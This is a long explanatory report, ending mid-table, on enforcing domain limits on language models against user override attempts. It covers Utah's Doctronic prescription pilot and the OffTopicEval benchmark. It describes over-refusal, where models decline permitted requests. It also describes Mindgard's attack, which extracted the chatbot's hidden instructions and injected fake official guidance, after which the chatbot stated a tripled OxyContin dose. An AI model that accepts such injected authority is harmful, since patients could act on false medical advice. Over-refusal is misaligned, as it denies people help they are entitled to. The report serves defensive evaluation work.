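# Keeping Language Models Within Expert-Set Limits When Users Try to Override Them

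## What a domain constraint is and where it can be enforced

A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of writing, that produces text in reply to text. Organisations that build assistants on these models, such as hospitals, banks and law firms, are called deployers. They usually want the assistant to do less than the underlying model could. A domain constraint is a limit, set by experts or the deployer, on what the model may say or do in one particular field, in addition to the general rules against harm that apply everywhere. Some users push against these limits out of ordinary need, while others use adversarial prompts, which are written to make the model break them.

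For example, a health assistant on a hospital's website is allowed to explain what a medicine is for, how it works and which side effects are common. It is not allowed to name a dose, because the right dose depends on the patient's weight, kidney function and other medicines, and the hospital's pharmacists want a person to consider those factors.

### Topic, conduct and harm

A topic limit fixes what the assistant may discuss. For the hospital's assistant, questions about medicines are in-domain and questions about tax returns are out-of-domain. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar example, a public health chatbot that somebody tries to turn into an adviser on tax fraud. The paper lists why this matters to the deployer: strangers run up its computing bill, an embarrassing answer ends up in the press, and the law may require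 it to verify the system, which nobody can do if the system will talk about anything.

Many out-of-domain questions are harmless. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2026) give the example of an appointment scheduler that should decline a school arithmetic question. They consider an assistant that answers it to have already escaped the deployer's control, and they treat the failure as a warning of worse ones. It may not be, because developers train models hardest against serious harm, and a model may well follow a serious limit more reliably than a trivial one. The failure is still a problem for a deployer who asked for a scheduler.

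The rule about doses is a conduct limit, which governs what the assistant may do within a permitted topic. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives another example, a maths tutor that must help a pupil without giving away the answer. Conduct limits are harder to enforce because the question may not show that the answer could break the rule. If a user asks how paracetamol works, an otherwise good answer can mention a dose even though the user wasn't trying to get one.

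General rules against harm come from the model's developer and apply in every deployment. For example, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that a model should put hard safety boundaries above a user's request for help making a bomb. But training against harm gives a model little reason to withhold the dose of a common painkiller, which is printed on the box, so a hospital that wants the dose withheld has to set that limit itself.

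### One stream of tokens

The obvious way to supply it is to tell the model. Deployers do this in the system prompt, a set of instructions that their software places in the model's input before the user's text. The effect of such an instruction depends on how a model generates text.

A model works on tokens, units about the size of a word or part of a word. From all the tokens so far it calculates a probability for every possible next token; the software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the calculation again. In the notation of Emde and colleagues, the probability that a model L gives the reply y to the input x is

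$$L(y \mid x) = \prod_{n=1}^{N} l(y_n \mid y_{<n}, x)$$

where N is the length of the reply and l gives the probability of its n-th token, given the input and the tokens already written. The input x contains the system prompt and the user's words, one after the other. An instruction never to name a dose makes replies with a dose in them much less probable. It does not remove them from the set of possible replies, and the user's words, which belong to the same x, can push their probability back up.

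Programmers solved a comparable problem in database queries by fixing the command in advance and passing the user's entry separately, so that the database never executes the entry as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argued that language models have no such separate channel, because inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". The post deals mainly with instructions that a third party hides in a document, but the mechanism is the same when the user types them.

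Developers use special markers to label where the system prompt ends, where the user's turn begins and which text is the model's own. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how much these labels matter inside the network. They trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity to detect which label a passage carried, using identical passages under every label so that only the label differed. They then ran the classifier on an ordinary conversation about gardening. It scored the model's private reasoning as reasoning at 85% with the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% with the whole conversation labelled as the user's. The style of the text affected the score more than the label did, and the researchers found a similar pattern in other models.

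Training can make a model follow the deployer's instructions far more reliably. OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions by source, with system messages first, then the developer (the deployer), then the user, then text returned by tools such as web search. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that extra training on simple conflicts between instructions raised a small model's score on developer–user conflicts from 0.83 to 0.95. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, reports 99.99% for its then flagship model on tests that include users trying to override higher-priority instructions. These are the company's own tests, and a deployer that runs a smaller or cheaper model cannot count on the same figure. Even a model that scores 99.99% can still give a forbidden reply, because no step of the calculation sets the probability of one to zero.

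### Where a limit can sit

The system prompt is one of several places where a limit can be enforced. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) surveys most of them and finds a recurring trade-off between how broad a range of behaviour a method covers and how strongly it enforces limits. The table shows the hospital's dose rule enforced in six places.

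| Place | The dose rule in that place | What a chat user can influence |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | A sentence that tells the model never to name a dose | Everything that follows the sentence in the same stream |
| Trained weights | Further training on conversations in which the model withholds the dose | The input to the weights, but not the weights |
| Components added to a frozen model | Extra trained parts that steer the model away from doses | The input, which the original network still processes in full |
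| Switchable modules | Knowledge of dosing in a separable part of the network, off for the public | Nothing about the switch, provided that a login and not the conversation controls it |
| Filters | A second model or program that blocks requests for a dose, or answers that contain one | The request directly, and the answer through the way the request is worded |
| Ordinary software | A fixed rule on the text of answers, or no connection to the prescribing system | The values that the rule checks, but not the rule |

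A system prompt covers the widest range of rules with the least work, since the deployer can write any rule in plain words, but Ramnauth and colleagues note that it cannot guarantee compliance. Training builds the rule into the weights, the stored numbers that the model calculates with, so no message can delete it. But the training examples cover a tiny part of what users may write, and whether the model follows the rule on the rest is a matter of probability.

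Some deployers prefer to freeze a model, leaving its existing weights unchanged, and train extra components alongside it. *System-Prompt Anchoring with Cross-Attention Layers* (Li, 2026) adds blocks that feed the system prompt into the network through a separate path. The user's text still passes through all the ordinary layers, and Li warns that the method is "not a hard security boundary".

All of these leave the knowledge in the model and try to stop it from coming out. Switchable modules let the operator remove the knowledge itself. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes a training method that gathers each sensitive field into its own module, which the operator switches off for users who don't need it. Users cannot turn the module back on by arguing with the model. This approach may not suit the dose rule, because an assistant has to know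 a good deal about a medicine to explain it, and knowledge of the dose may not separate cleanly from the rest.

A filter runs outside the model and checks the request, the answer or both, so a deployer can update it without changing the model. Many filters are trained models that sort text into a fixed list of categories. Ramnauth and colleagues point out that these filters miss what falls outside the list or the examples they learned from.

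Ordinary software is the most rigid option. The hospital's programmers might block every answer with a number before "mg", and no user's argument could lift the block. But the rule would let "two tablets" through, and it would block an explanation of a cholesterol result in mg/dL. Fixed rules work better for restricting actions than for restricting meaning. David C advises designers to focus more on safeguards outside the model that limit what the whole system can do, and less on keeping hostile text away from the model. For example, an assistant with no connection to the prescribing system can't issue a prescription, whatever a user writes.

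### Chat access and possession of the weights

How well a limit holds depends on the access available to the person trying to override it. The threat model here (the assumption about the attacker) is a user with only chat access. This user can type anything, read the replies, rephrase and start again as often as the service allows, and may know that the rule exists. The user cannot edit the system prompt, change the weights, switch a module on or off, or see the probabilities behind a reply. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes three levels of access: full knowledge of the model, access to its output scores, and access to only the generated text, which is the level a chat user has.

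A user who tries to override these limits may mean no harm. Emde and colleagues define a successful attack from the deployer's side, as any input that draws out a coherent response beyond what the deployer intended. By this definition, a parent who falsely claims to be a nurse to find out the dose for a feverish child is an adversary.

Someone who holds the weights poses a different threat, because they can leave out the system prompt, run the model without its filter, delete an added component and retrain the rest. Roland and colleagues observe that refusal training and filters leave the underlying capability intact, and they test retraining as a separate attack. A hospital that runs an openly published model faces a threat between that of a chat user and that of someone who holds the weights. Its patients can only chat with the hospital's copy, but any of them can download another copy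 and practice attacks on it, and some attacks work even across models from different families.

### Two rates

Testers need two numbers to describe how well a limit works.

$$\text{violation rate} = \frac{\text{responses that break the constraint}}{\text{responses tested}}$$

$$\text{false refusal rate} = \frac{\text{permitted requests that the system declines}}{\text{permitted requests tested}}$$

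Papers that count successful attacks refer to the violation rate as the attack success rate. A judge, which can be a person, a program or another model, decides whether a response broke the constraint, and judges disagree.

Suppose the hospital tests its assistant with 100 permitted questions about medicines and 100 forbidden requests for a dose. A model that refuses everything has a violation rate of 0% because it never names a dose, but it is useless because its false refusal rate is 100%. A model that answers everything has the opposite rates. A more plausible model names a dose in 10 of the forbidden cases and wrongly declines 8 of the permitted questions, so its violation rate is 10% and its false refusal rate is 8%. Training can drift towards refusing everything because, as OpenAI notes, a model can learn to maximise its safety score by refusing benign requests. Some researchers therefore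 combine performance on the two sets of questions into a single score, such as the harmonic mean that Lei and colleagues use, which falls to zero if the score on either set does.

The violation rate depends on which responses are counted. If the plausible model also gives a dose in 3 of its answers to permitted questions, it has 13 violations in 200 responses. A tester who counts all 200 will report 6.5%, while one who counts only the 100 questions that ask for a dose will report 10%. Real traffic is also far from evenly split between the two kinds of question. If 10 of 1,000 questions ask for a dose, a 10% violation rate and an 8% wrongful refusal rate would produce about one violation and about 79 wrongly refused patients. A deployer may accept that tradeoff where a single dose could kill someone, but it would be hard to defend for an assistant that books appointments.

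### Fixed and adaptive tests

Both rates depend on the requests that the testers chose. In a fixed test, which much of the literature calls static, the adversarial prompts are set before the test begins and don't change in response to the system. In an adaptive test, the attacker watches how the system responds and revises the next attempt. A user who wants a dose and has time to keep trying behaves like an adaptive attacker.

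A fixed set of test prompts gives only a lower bound on what a persistent user can achieve. If 2 of 50 prepared prompts produce a dose, the user could send those two, but the result doesn't show what untested prompts would produce. Repetition also helps the user. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and a user who learns from each refusal should do better than that. OpenAI's multi-turn tests of resistance to harmful requests account for this by allowing n attempts and passing the model only if it withholds unsafe help in all of them.

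Attacks can succeed far more often in adaptive tests than in fixed ones. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences adaptively and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found success rates of up to 50% against defences that had looked strong on a fixed benchmark. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that fixed disguises hardly work any more on three recent Anthropic models, and that adaptive attacks account for most of the remaining successes. These results concern harmful requests and hijacked agents. Models have been trained far less to follow a hospital's rule about doses than to follow rules against weapons, so there is little reason to expect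 the hospital's rule to hold better under the same attacks.

An adaptive test also gives only a lower bound on the risk, though a higher and more realistic one, because a more patient attacker may succeed where the testers gave up. An upper bound requires a mathematical proof that covers every possible prompt, which a certificate provides.

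## Utah's prescription assistant: limits on what the chatbot says and on what the system does

Since January 2026, patients in Utah have used a service that combines several of these limits. The state lets Doctronic, a New York health technology company, renew prescriptions through an AI chatbot, a task the law normally reserves for licensed professionals. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that the patient picks a medicine, answers some questions and pays $4. Utah can allow this because its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy may temporarily suspend particular rules while a company tests a product.

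Doctronic relies on different limits for forbidden text, such as a dose the chatbot names against its instructions, and forbidden actions, such as sending a pharmacy an order for that dose. A security firm has broken the limits on text in the company's public chatbot.

### How a renewal works

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft" in its title, sets the terms of the pilot. Doctronic's AI may renew only the 192 medicines the agreement lists, many of them common treatments for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes. A licensed clinician must already have prescribed the medicine, and the AI may renew it only for 30, 60 or 90 days. The AI may not start a new prescription, change a treatment plan or handle controlled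 substances, a legal category of drugs with a risk of abuse that includes opioid painkillers such as OxyContin.

A renewal goes through six steps:

1. The patient creates an account and proves their identity through an outside verification company.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Software reads the drug and dose from the picture and matches the name to the account.
3. Doctronic looks up the patient in Surescripts, a national network of pharmacy records. If the record shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a doctor licensed in Utah.
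4. The chatbot asks what the medicine is for, whether it works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health.
5. The AI applies clinical guidelines and either approves the renewal or refers the case to a doctor.
6. The approved renewal goes to the pharmacy with a label that identifies it as AI-generated, and the pharmacist can refer it to a Doctronic doctor.

Review by doctors is a further limit, which loosens in phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor must approve every renewal before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 1,000, doctors review every decision afterwards. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month. If they pick a tenth of the renewals at random, a single wrong one has a 90% chance of going unreviewed. Even with 20 wrong renewals, the chance of missing all of them would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, and a doctor might catch a wrong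 renewal only after the patient had taken the medicine.

The conversation with the chatbot matters most in steps 4 and 5. The Surescripts check is much harder for a user to influence, because it compares values from pharmacies, and nothing the user types can change them.

### Mindgard's test of the public chatbot

Mindgard, a London firm that sells security tests for AI systems, examined the chatbot on Doctronic's public website in January 2026 and published its findings in March. Its testers got the chatbot to reveal some of its hidden instructions, then gave it made-up official guidance, presented as an update to its knowledge. Researchers have since measured how false claims of authority affect a medical model. Tests across many models show how often limits written only in a system prompt fail.

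Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* reports that the chatbot falsely stated that the authorities had suspended COVID-19 vaccines, gave three times the typical OxyContin dose as the standard one, and reclassified methamphetamine as an unrestricted treatment. Aaron Portnoy, Mindgard's chief product officer, called such systems "some of the easiest things that I've broken in my entire career".

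Mindgard says it contacted Doctronic's support team on 23 January and received an automated message two days later saying the issue was resolved. Mindgard wrote again on 27 January to say the flaws remained, and Doctronic closed the ticket a second time. These findings show that the chatbot's limits could fail, but they don't give a violation rate, which would require a count of all the attempts.

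### The reply from Doctronic and the state

Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-chief executive, gave the company's fullest reply in MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah’s Rx Refill Bot*. He said Mindgard had tested a different system. The Utah version takes medicines from the patient's records, renews only what a clinician has already prescribed, checks doses against outside clinical databases and refers unusual behaviour to a doctor. A user might persuade the chatbot to promise a forbidden drug, but the conversation cannot change the code that enforces the drug list. Pavelle also said that the manipulation took place in a single session and did not affect other users, and that text from a chatbot does not authorise a prescription. He told Axios that Doctronic excludes controlled substances from all its programmes "regardless of what appears in a conversation or generated note".

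Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy largely agreed. It said on its web page about the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that the safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users and that "hard stops" prevent unauthorised dispensing of controlled substances. The signed agreement also supports part of Pavelle's argument, because it excludes every other service on Doctronic's website. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, told MedCity News that his firm could not prove or disprove that a separate version of the chatbot existed.

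The company's reply is convincing about OxyContin, since a chatbot's statement about the dose does not give a patient any tablets. It is weaker on the vaccine claim, because a person who believes that claim can act on it without a prescription. The company's better answer there is that the effect lasted one session, and only the user who introduced the false claim read it.

However, SC Media reported that some of the altered content could outlast the session. The chatbot writes a SOAP note, a standard clinical summary, and Mindgard got the tripled OxyContin dose into one. The note could not authorise a prescription, but it could go to a human clinician for approval and influence that clinician's decision.

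A doctor who reads a note with a tripled opioid dose has good reason to stop, and Doctronic's ban on controlled substances should block the order anyway. A modest increase in a blood-pressure medicine would look far less suspicious, and the ban wouldn't apply. Pavelle accepted that "you never know" whether people will try to get improper doses of listed drugs, but doubted there was much of a black market for statins, which lower cholesterol. His answer covers only resale, and a worried patient may also seek a higher dose because they believe they need it.

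### One forbidden request, step by step

Suppose a patient with a real OxyContin prescription convinces the Utah chatbot that triple the dose is now standard, and asks for a renewal at that dose. The table shows what happens to this request at each stage of the pipeline. It also shows, for comparison, what happens when a patient who takes apixaban, a blood thinner on the list, hides recent bleeding.

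| Limit | OxyContin at triple the dose | Apixaban at the usual dose, bleeding hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's instructions | May fail, as they did on the public chatbot | No effect, because the request looks normal |
| Identity check and photograph | No effect, because the patient and the bottle are real | No effect, for the same reason |
| Drug list | Stops the request, because oxycodone, the drug in OxyContin, is not on the list | No effect, because apixaban is on the list |
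| Surescripts record | Should expose the difference in dose | No effect, because the doses match |
| Medical questions | May fail if the AI accepts the false guidance | Fail, because the patient gives false answers |
| Doctor's approval in phase one | Should stop the request, because the drug and dose are plainly wrong | May fail, because the doctor sees the same false answers |

The drug list stops the first request even if the chatbot has already agreed to it. The software compares the drug's name with 192 entries, so it doesn't matter how persuasive the user was. This is true only if Doctronic built the check the way the agreement and Pavelle describe it.

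The second patient only has to lie, without using any adversarial technique. A doctor who renews prescriptions online could fall for the same lie, but a doctor with the patient's full health record might see a recent blood test or hospital stay that contradicts it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) acknowledges this difference, calling Surescripts a "fill record" and a full health record a "clinical narrative". It adds that pharmacists, telehealth services and busy clinics often renew prescriptions without the full record. The office therefore recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book a free video appointment, without requiring either.

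### The medical board's objections and the pilot's results

The state's doctors objected mainly to cases like the second one. On 20 April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It argued that every renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board also complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live.

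The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of its licensing division and AI office replied that a doctor still approved every renewal and that the AI office could change or cancel the pilot if it missed safety benchmarks. However, a doctor approves every renewal only in phase one, and the later phases are meant to let the AI renew prescriptions without prior approval.

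The May memorandum tightened some limits. It called for the removal of flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* reported in July that the state had taken a drug of this kind off the list. For apixaban and two other drugs that reduce clotting, the memorandum proposed asking fixed questions about bleeding before every renewal and sending any positive answer to a doctor. It also proposed regular doctor's visits and up-to-date laboratory results. The questions would not catch a patient who lies, but a blood test or an examination might.

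Users cannot change the drug list, but the state and the company can. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Pavelle said that Doctronic hopes to add medicines, possibly including injectable drugs, once it has shown the system to be safe. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* cites a warning from Michelle Mello of Stanford about this kind of "scope creep", in which a company expands an approved tool with less scrutiny than it first received.

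The state has released results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest. A second doctor reviewed those, and at least one doctor considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of all the recommended renewals. The doctors considered 31% of the referrals overly cautious, so about 9 in 100 cases went to a doctor unnecessarily. An unnecessary referral resembles a false refusal but harms the patient less, because a doctor can still approve the renewal.

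These figures are weak evidence of resistance to manipulation. Doctronic's own doctors judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so they could agree with a renewal based on a patient's lie. The American College of Physicians argued in June that agreement rates alone do not show that the system is safe to use independently. Utah has since started an outside evaluation, according to the slides in the state's *Healthcare AI*.

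In August the pilot was still in phase one. Nonalgorithmic describes the threshold as 250 requests in each group of medicines, rather than the 250 patients in the signed agreement. This difference may explain the slow progress. The Nonalgorithmic article also cites data published in October by the radio station KUER, which show that patients made 2,317 requests from January to September and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them.

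No published results show how often the pilot system breaks its limits when users try to make it do so. Pavelle says Doctronic runs its own adversarial tests, but the public evidence that the Utah version would withstand Mindgard's methods is only its design and the company's assurances. An outside team could settle much of this by repeating the attack on the pilot system with test accounts and recording both what the chatbot writes and what orders reach a dummy pharmacy.

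### Nolla Health's new acne prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah began a second pilot, which allows an AI system from the company Nolla Health to issue new prescriptions for acne (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Doctronic's agreement forbids new prescriptions. The Nolla pilot lasts one year and covers only treatments applied to the skin (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*).

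A new prescription can't be checked against an earlier one, which is how Doctronic's patients are protected from an altered dose. Nolla's system relies more on what the patient reports, and the state compensates by limiting it to a much shorter list of drugs. A patient who deceives the AI might get an unsuitable cream, but could not get an opioid or a blood thinner.

The state also changed how it handles such pilots. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a review by independent clinicians and a working group of the medical board. The May memorandum asked Doctronic to delete a clause in its terms of service stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". Nolla must accept legal responsibility from the start. Under the office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla's terms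 may not limit its liability for harm from the AI's outputs.

Doctors approve every prescription before it is issued for Nolla's first 100 patients, compared with the first 250 in Doctronic's pilot. They then review Nolla's decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and check a weekly sample after that. If they find no serious errors among the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be about 3%, because at that rate the chance of seeing no errors in 100 cases is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or roughly 5%. For Doctronic's 250 patients, the same calculation gives about 1.2%. Both figures assume that later patients resemble the earlier ones, and neither applies to users who try to deceive the system.

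## OffTopicEval: limits written only in the system prompt

In Utah, the drug list and the pharmacy record can stop a forbidden order even after the chatbot has agreed to it. An assistant without such checks depends entirely on its system prompt to stay within its limits. Lei and colleagues built the OffTopicEval benchmark to measure how well the prompt works on its own. The benchmark measures what they call operational safety, a model's ability to answer the questions its deployer allows and refuse all others.

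OffTopicEval tested 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and six closed models, which companies offer only as a service. All 26 date from 2024 or 2025. The best closed models nearly always kept to the limits in their system prompts. Most of the open models answered the large majority of forbidden questions when the questions were rewritten to look like part of the job.

### The assistants and their questions

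The researchers wrote 21 system prompts that each turn a general model into an assistant with one job, such as booking medical appointments, explaining loans or tracking parcels. Each prompt is about a page long and describes the role, lists allowed and forbidden behaviour, supplies a fixed sentence for declining and gives examples of good replies. It also warns the model about manipulation. For instance, the appointment scheduler's prompt tells the model to ignore any unrelated request that a user hides inside a scheduling question.

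GPT-5 wrote 50 permitted multiple-choice questions for each assistant. Three annotators read the assistant's policy and marked each question as in-domain or out-of-domain. The researchers replaced questions that failed this check and kept only those on which all three annotators agreed.

The forbidden questions come from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of school, university and professional knowledge. The researchers kept 3,351 short factual questions and asked every assistant all of them. A small model had screened each question for relevance to only one randomly chosen assistant, so a few may fall within the scope of another.

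Llama-3.3 70B, a model from Meta, then rewrote every forbidden question separately for each assistant, producing 70,371 disguised questions in English. Each rewrite presents the question as part of the assistant's routine work and may add that refusing would break some procedure. For a banking assistant, a school arithmetic problem might be reworded as paperwork about a transaction, but answering it would still take the same arithmetic. The researchers call these questions "adaptive" because they fit each assistant, although the test is fixed, not adaptive, in the usual sense of those terms.

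The benchmark counts only whether the model accepted or refused, which is fairly simple to judge. Judging is harder when a response must be weighed against conflicting instructions. *IF-RewardBench* (2026), a test of models that act as judges, found that they tend to prefer responses that obey the user and violate the system prompt. A deployer who relies on such a judge could undercount violations.

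### Whether the rewriting changed the questions

A disguised question is a fair test only if its content is still out-of-domain. To check this, Lei and colleagues had another model, Mistral 24B, extract the core of each original question and its rewrite and compare the two. It found a match in 98.55% of cases. When both versions were multiple-choice questions, the researchers also compared the answers and reported that they agreed in about 98.97% of cases.

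The paper's appendix contains a much lower figure. Five models gave the same answer to the original questions and the versions rewritten for the banking assistant only 73–77% of the time, and their accuracy was 12 to 14 points lower on the rewritten versions. The rewriting may have changed the meaning of some questions, or the added office detail may have distracted the models from questions whose meaning hadn't changed.

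The main result would hold even under the less favourable explanation. Alibaba's Qwen-3 235B refused 28.70% of the disguised questions. If a quarter of those questions were invalid and the model answered every invalid one, it would still have refused only about 38% of the valid ones.

### The operational safety score

Let A be the percentage of permitted questions that a model accepts. Let R be its average refusal rate on forbidden questions, with the plain and disguised sets weighted equally:

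$$R = \frac{R_{\text{plain}} + R_{\text{disguised}}}{2}$$

The operational safety score (OS) is the harmonic mean of A and R, which is 2 divided by the sum of their reciprocals. Multiplying the top and bottom by AR gives the form in the paper:

$$\text{OS} = \frac{2}{\frac{1}{A} + \frac{1}{R}} = \frac{2AR}{A + R}$$

A model that refuses everything would score 50 under an ordinary average, but it scores zero under OffTopicEval's mean. *Influence of Prompt Engineering on Small Language Models for Guarded Query Routing* (Šléher et al., 2026) uses the same mean to score a system that sends questions to legal, financial or medical experts.

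Qwen-3 235B accepted 99.05% of permitted questions, refused 99.32% of plain forbidden ones and refused 28.70% of disguised ones:

$$R = \frac{99.32 + 28.70}{2} = 64.01 \qquad \text{OS} = \frac{2 \times 99.05 \times 64.01}{99.05 + 64.01} \approx 77.77$$

One model earned a seemingly respectable score of 77.77 despite answering 71% of the disguised questions. Plain questions make up half of R, so they can hide a near-total failure on the disguised ones. A model that accepted every permitted question, refused every plain forbidden question and answered every disguised one would still score 66.7.

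A model can also score high while wrongly refusing many permitted questions. Mistral 24B has the highest score in the paper's main table, at 79.96, because it refused 76.44% of disguised questions. But it accepted only 73.14% of permitted ones. At that rate, it would wrongly refuse about 269 of 1,000 permitted questions, compared with about 10 for Qwen-3 235B. A clinic whose patients mostly want appointments would probably prefer Qwen despite its lower score.

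Mistral may wrongly refuse real patients less often, since they do not ask a scheduler multiple-choice questions. A model told to help with bookings has some reason to refuse a quiz about them, so the false refusal rates in this benchmark are a rough guide at best.

### Results by family, size and language

The table shows English results for nine of the models, as percentages.

| Model | Permitted, accepted | Plain forbidden, refused | Disguised, refused | Score |
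|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.81 | 95.14 | 95.24 | 97.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.76 | 99.90 | 99.19 | 97.09 |
| GPT-5 | 99.05 | 98.38 | 63.35 | 89.04 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.14 | 99.91 | 76.44 | 79.96 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.05 | 99.32 | 28.70 | 77.77 |
| Phi-4 15B | 95.14 | 83.74 | 27.75 | 70.30 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.90 | 7.90 | 77.96 | 60.05 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.62 | 69.73 | 4.21 | 53.93 |
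| Llama-3.1 8B | 99.52 | 25.47 | 1.62 | 23.84 |

The two best closed models, from Anthropic and Google, are far ahead of every open model in the main table. Price seems to matter as well as maker, because cheaper closed models did much worse. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused only 37.32% of disguised questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini refused 92.68% of them but also refused 35% of permitted questions. OffTopicEval also shows that high-scoring models can fail, with Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 each answering a programming question after a further, undisclosed rewrite.

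Among the open families in the main table, Qwen has the highest average score at about 71, followed by OpenAI's GPT-OSS (68), Mistral (65), Microsoft's Phi (59), Google's Gemma (52) and Llama (39). Each average covers just two models, and scores can differ more within a family than between families. Mistral's smaller model scored 50.47, almost 30 points below its larger one.

Some averages in the paper's text do not match its tables. The text gives average rates of about 92% for accepting permitted questions and 64% for refusing plain forbidden ones, but the 12 models in the main table average 88.2% and 69.7%. Those models refuse 25.8% of disguised questions. The introduction also gives 70.72% as the failure rate of three capable models on disguised questions, but their failure rate actually rose by 70.72 percentage points, from 12.24% to 82.96%.

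Size helps up to a point. In the Qwen-3 family without reasoning, the models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights scored 30.78 and 17.40, while all those with at least 8 billion scored above 65. Above 8 billion, larger models were not reliably better. The 8-billion model scored 79.28, slightly higher than the 235-billion one, because it refused more disguised questions, though it also refused about one permitted question in eight.

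The researchers translated the questions into Chinese and Hindi and found the same weakness, though the disguises worked less well than in English. Across the 12 models in the main table, the average refusal rate on disguised questions rises from 25.8% in English to 33.5% in Chinese and 44.2% in Hindi. Part of the increase is general caution, since acceptance of permitted questions also falls, from 88.2% in English to 80.5% in Hindi. Translation may also have weakened the disguises, which Llama wrote in English.

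Several Gemma and Phi scores in Chinese and Hindi don't match the paper's formula. For example, OffTopicEval reports that Gemma-3 12B drops to 13.9 in Chinese, but the model's acceptance and refusal rates give a score of about 39. For those two families, the underlying rates are safer to rely on than the scores.

### Reasoning mode

Many recent models can write out their reasoning before they answer. Lei and colleagues compared Qwen-3 models with and without this mode and concluded that reasoning makes models easier to draw off topic, probably because it can lead them to accept a disguised request. The average score fell from 58.09 without reasoning to 44.17 with it.

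With reasoning on, the scores of two models of nearly the same size moved in opposite directions. Qwen-3 32B's score fell from 71.61 to 34.17, and its refusal rate on plain forbidden questions fell from 96.52% to 37.91%. Qwen-3 30B's score rose from 65.10 to 88.64, well above Mistral's score in the main table, and its refusal rate on disguised questions rose from 23.95% to 93.10%.

The paper's list of model versions suggests why. For the 30B and 4B models, the only two that improved, the researchers compared separate releases, one trained to reason and one trained to answer directly. The other five models, including the 32B, all got worse, and each used a single set of weights with reasoning switched on or off.

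So the gains may come from the later training of the separate releases, and the results do not show that reasoning is harmful in general. But a deployer who tests an assistant in one mode and then switches to the other can lose most of the protection, even with the same system prompt and weights.

### Longer prompts and longer conversations

The researchers also tested how much each part of the system prompt contributes by dividing the prompts into eight parts and adding them one at a time for five open models. With only the opening role description, Llama-3.3 70B refused 18.38% of plain forbidden questions. Listing the forbidden behaviour raised this to 32.55%, and adding the fifth part raised it to 73.45%.

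In the published prompts, the fifth part contains the rules about manipulation. Adding it produced the largest increase in refusals of disguised questions for Mistral 24B, from 31.27% to 72.49%, and for Phi-4, from 7.56% to 25.49%. A deployer therefore gains a good deal by describing the tricks users may try as well as the topics off limits. Adding the worked examples and the closing summary tended to lower refusals slightly.

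OffTopicEval concludes that prompt length has little effect on how often models accept permitted questions, but Mistral accepted 90.57% of them with the shortest prompt and 71.73% with the full one. Llama-3.3 refused at most 5% of disguised questions, whatever the prompt contained.

The figures above come from single questions. In a two-turn experiment with the human resources assistant, each model first received a disguised question it was likely to answer, then another forbidden question. Llama-3.3's refusal rate fell from 99.60% to 52.99% when the second question was plain, and from 68.92% to 2.79% when it was disguised. Mistral 24B still refused nearly every plain question, but its refusal rate on disguised ones fell from 92.92% to 29.17%.

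This probably happens because the conversation now contains an example of the assistant answering an off-topic question. A deployer could reduce the effect by starting a new conversation after a suspected violation, but the software would first have to detect the violation.

### Restating the policy or the question

Lei and colleagues suspected that a long disguised question weakens the system prompt's influence because it comes right before the model's reply. They tried two remedies, each a short instruction added after the user's text. The first, P-ground, directs the model to set aside the preceding text, return to the system prompt and then deal with the question. The second, Q-ground, has it rewrite the question in its shortest form before responding, which should remove the disguise.

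The table gives the English scores.

| Model | No remedy | Policy restated (P-ground) | Question restated (Q-ground) |
|---|---|---|---|
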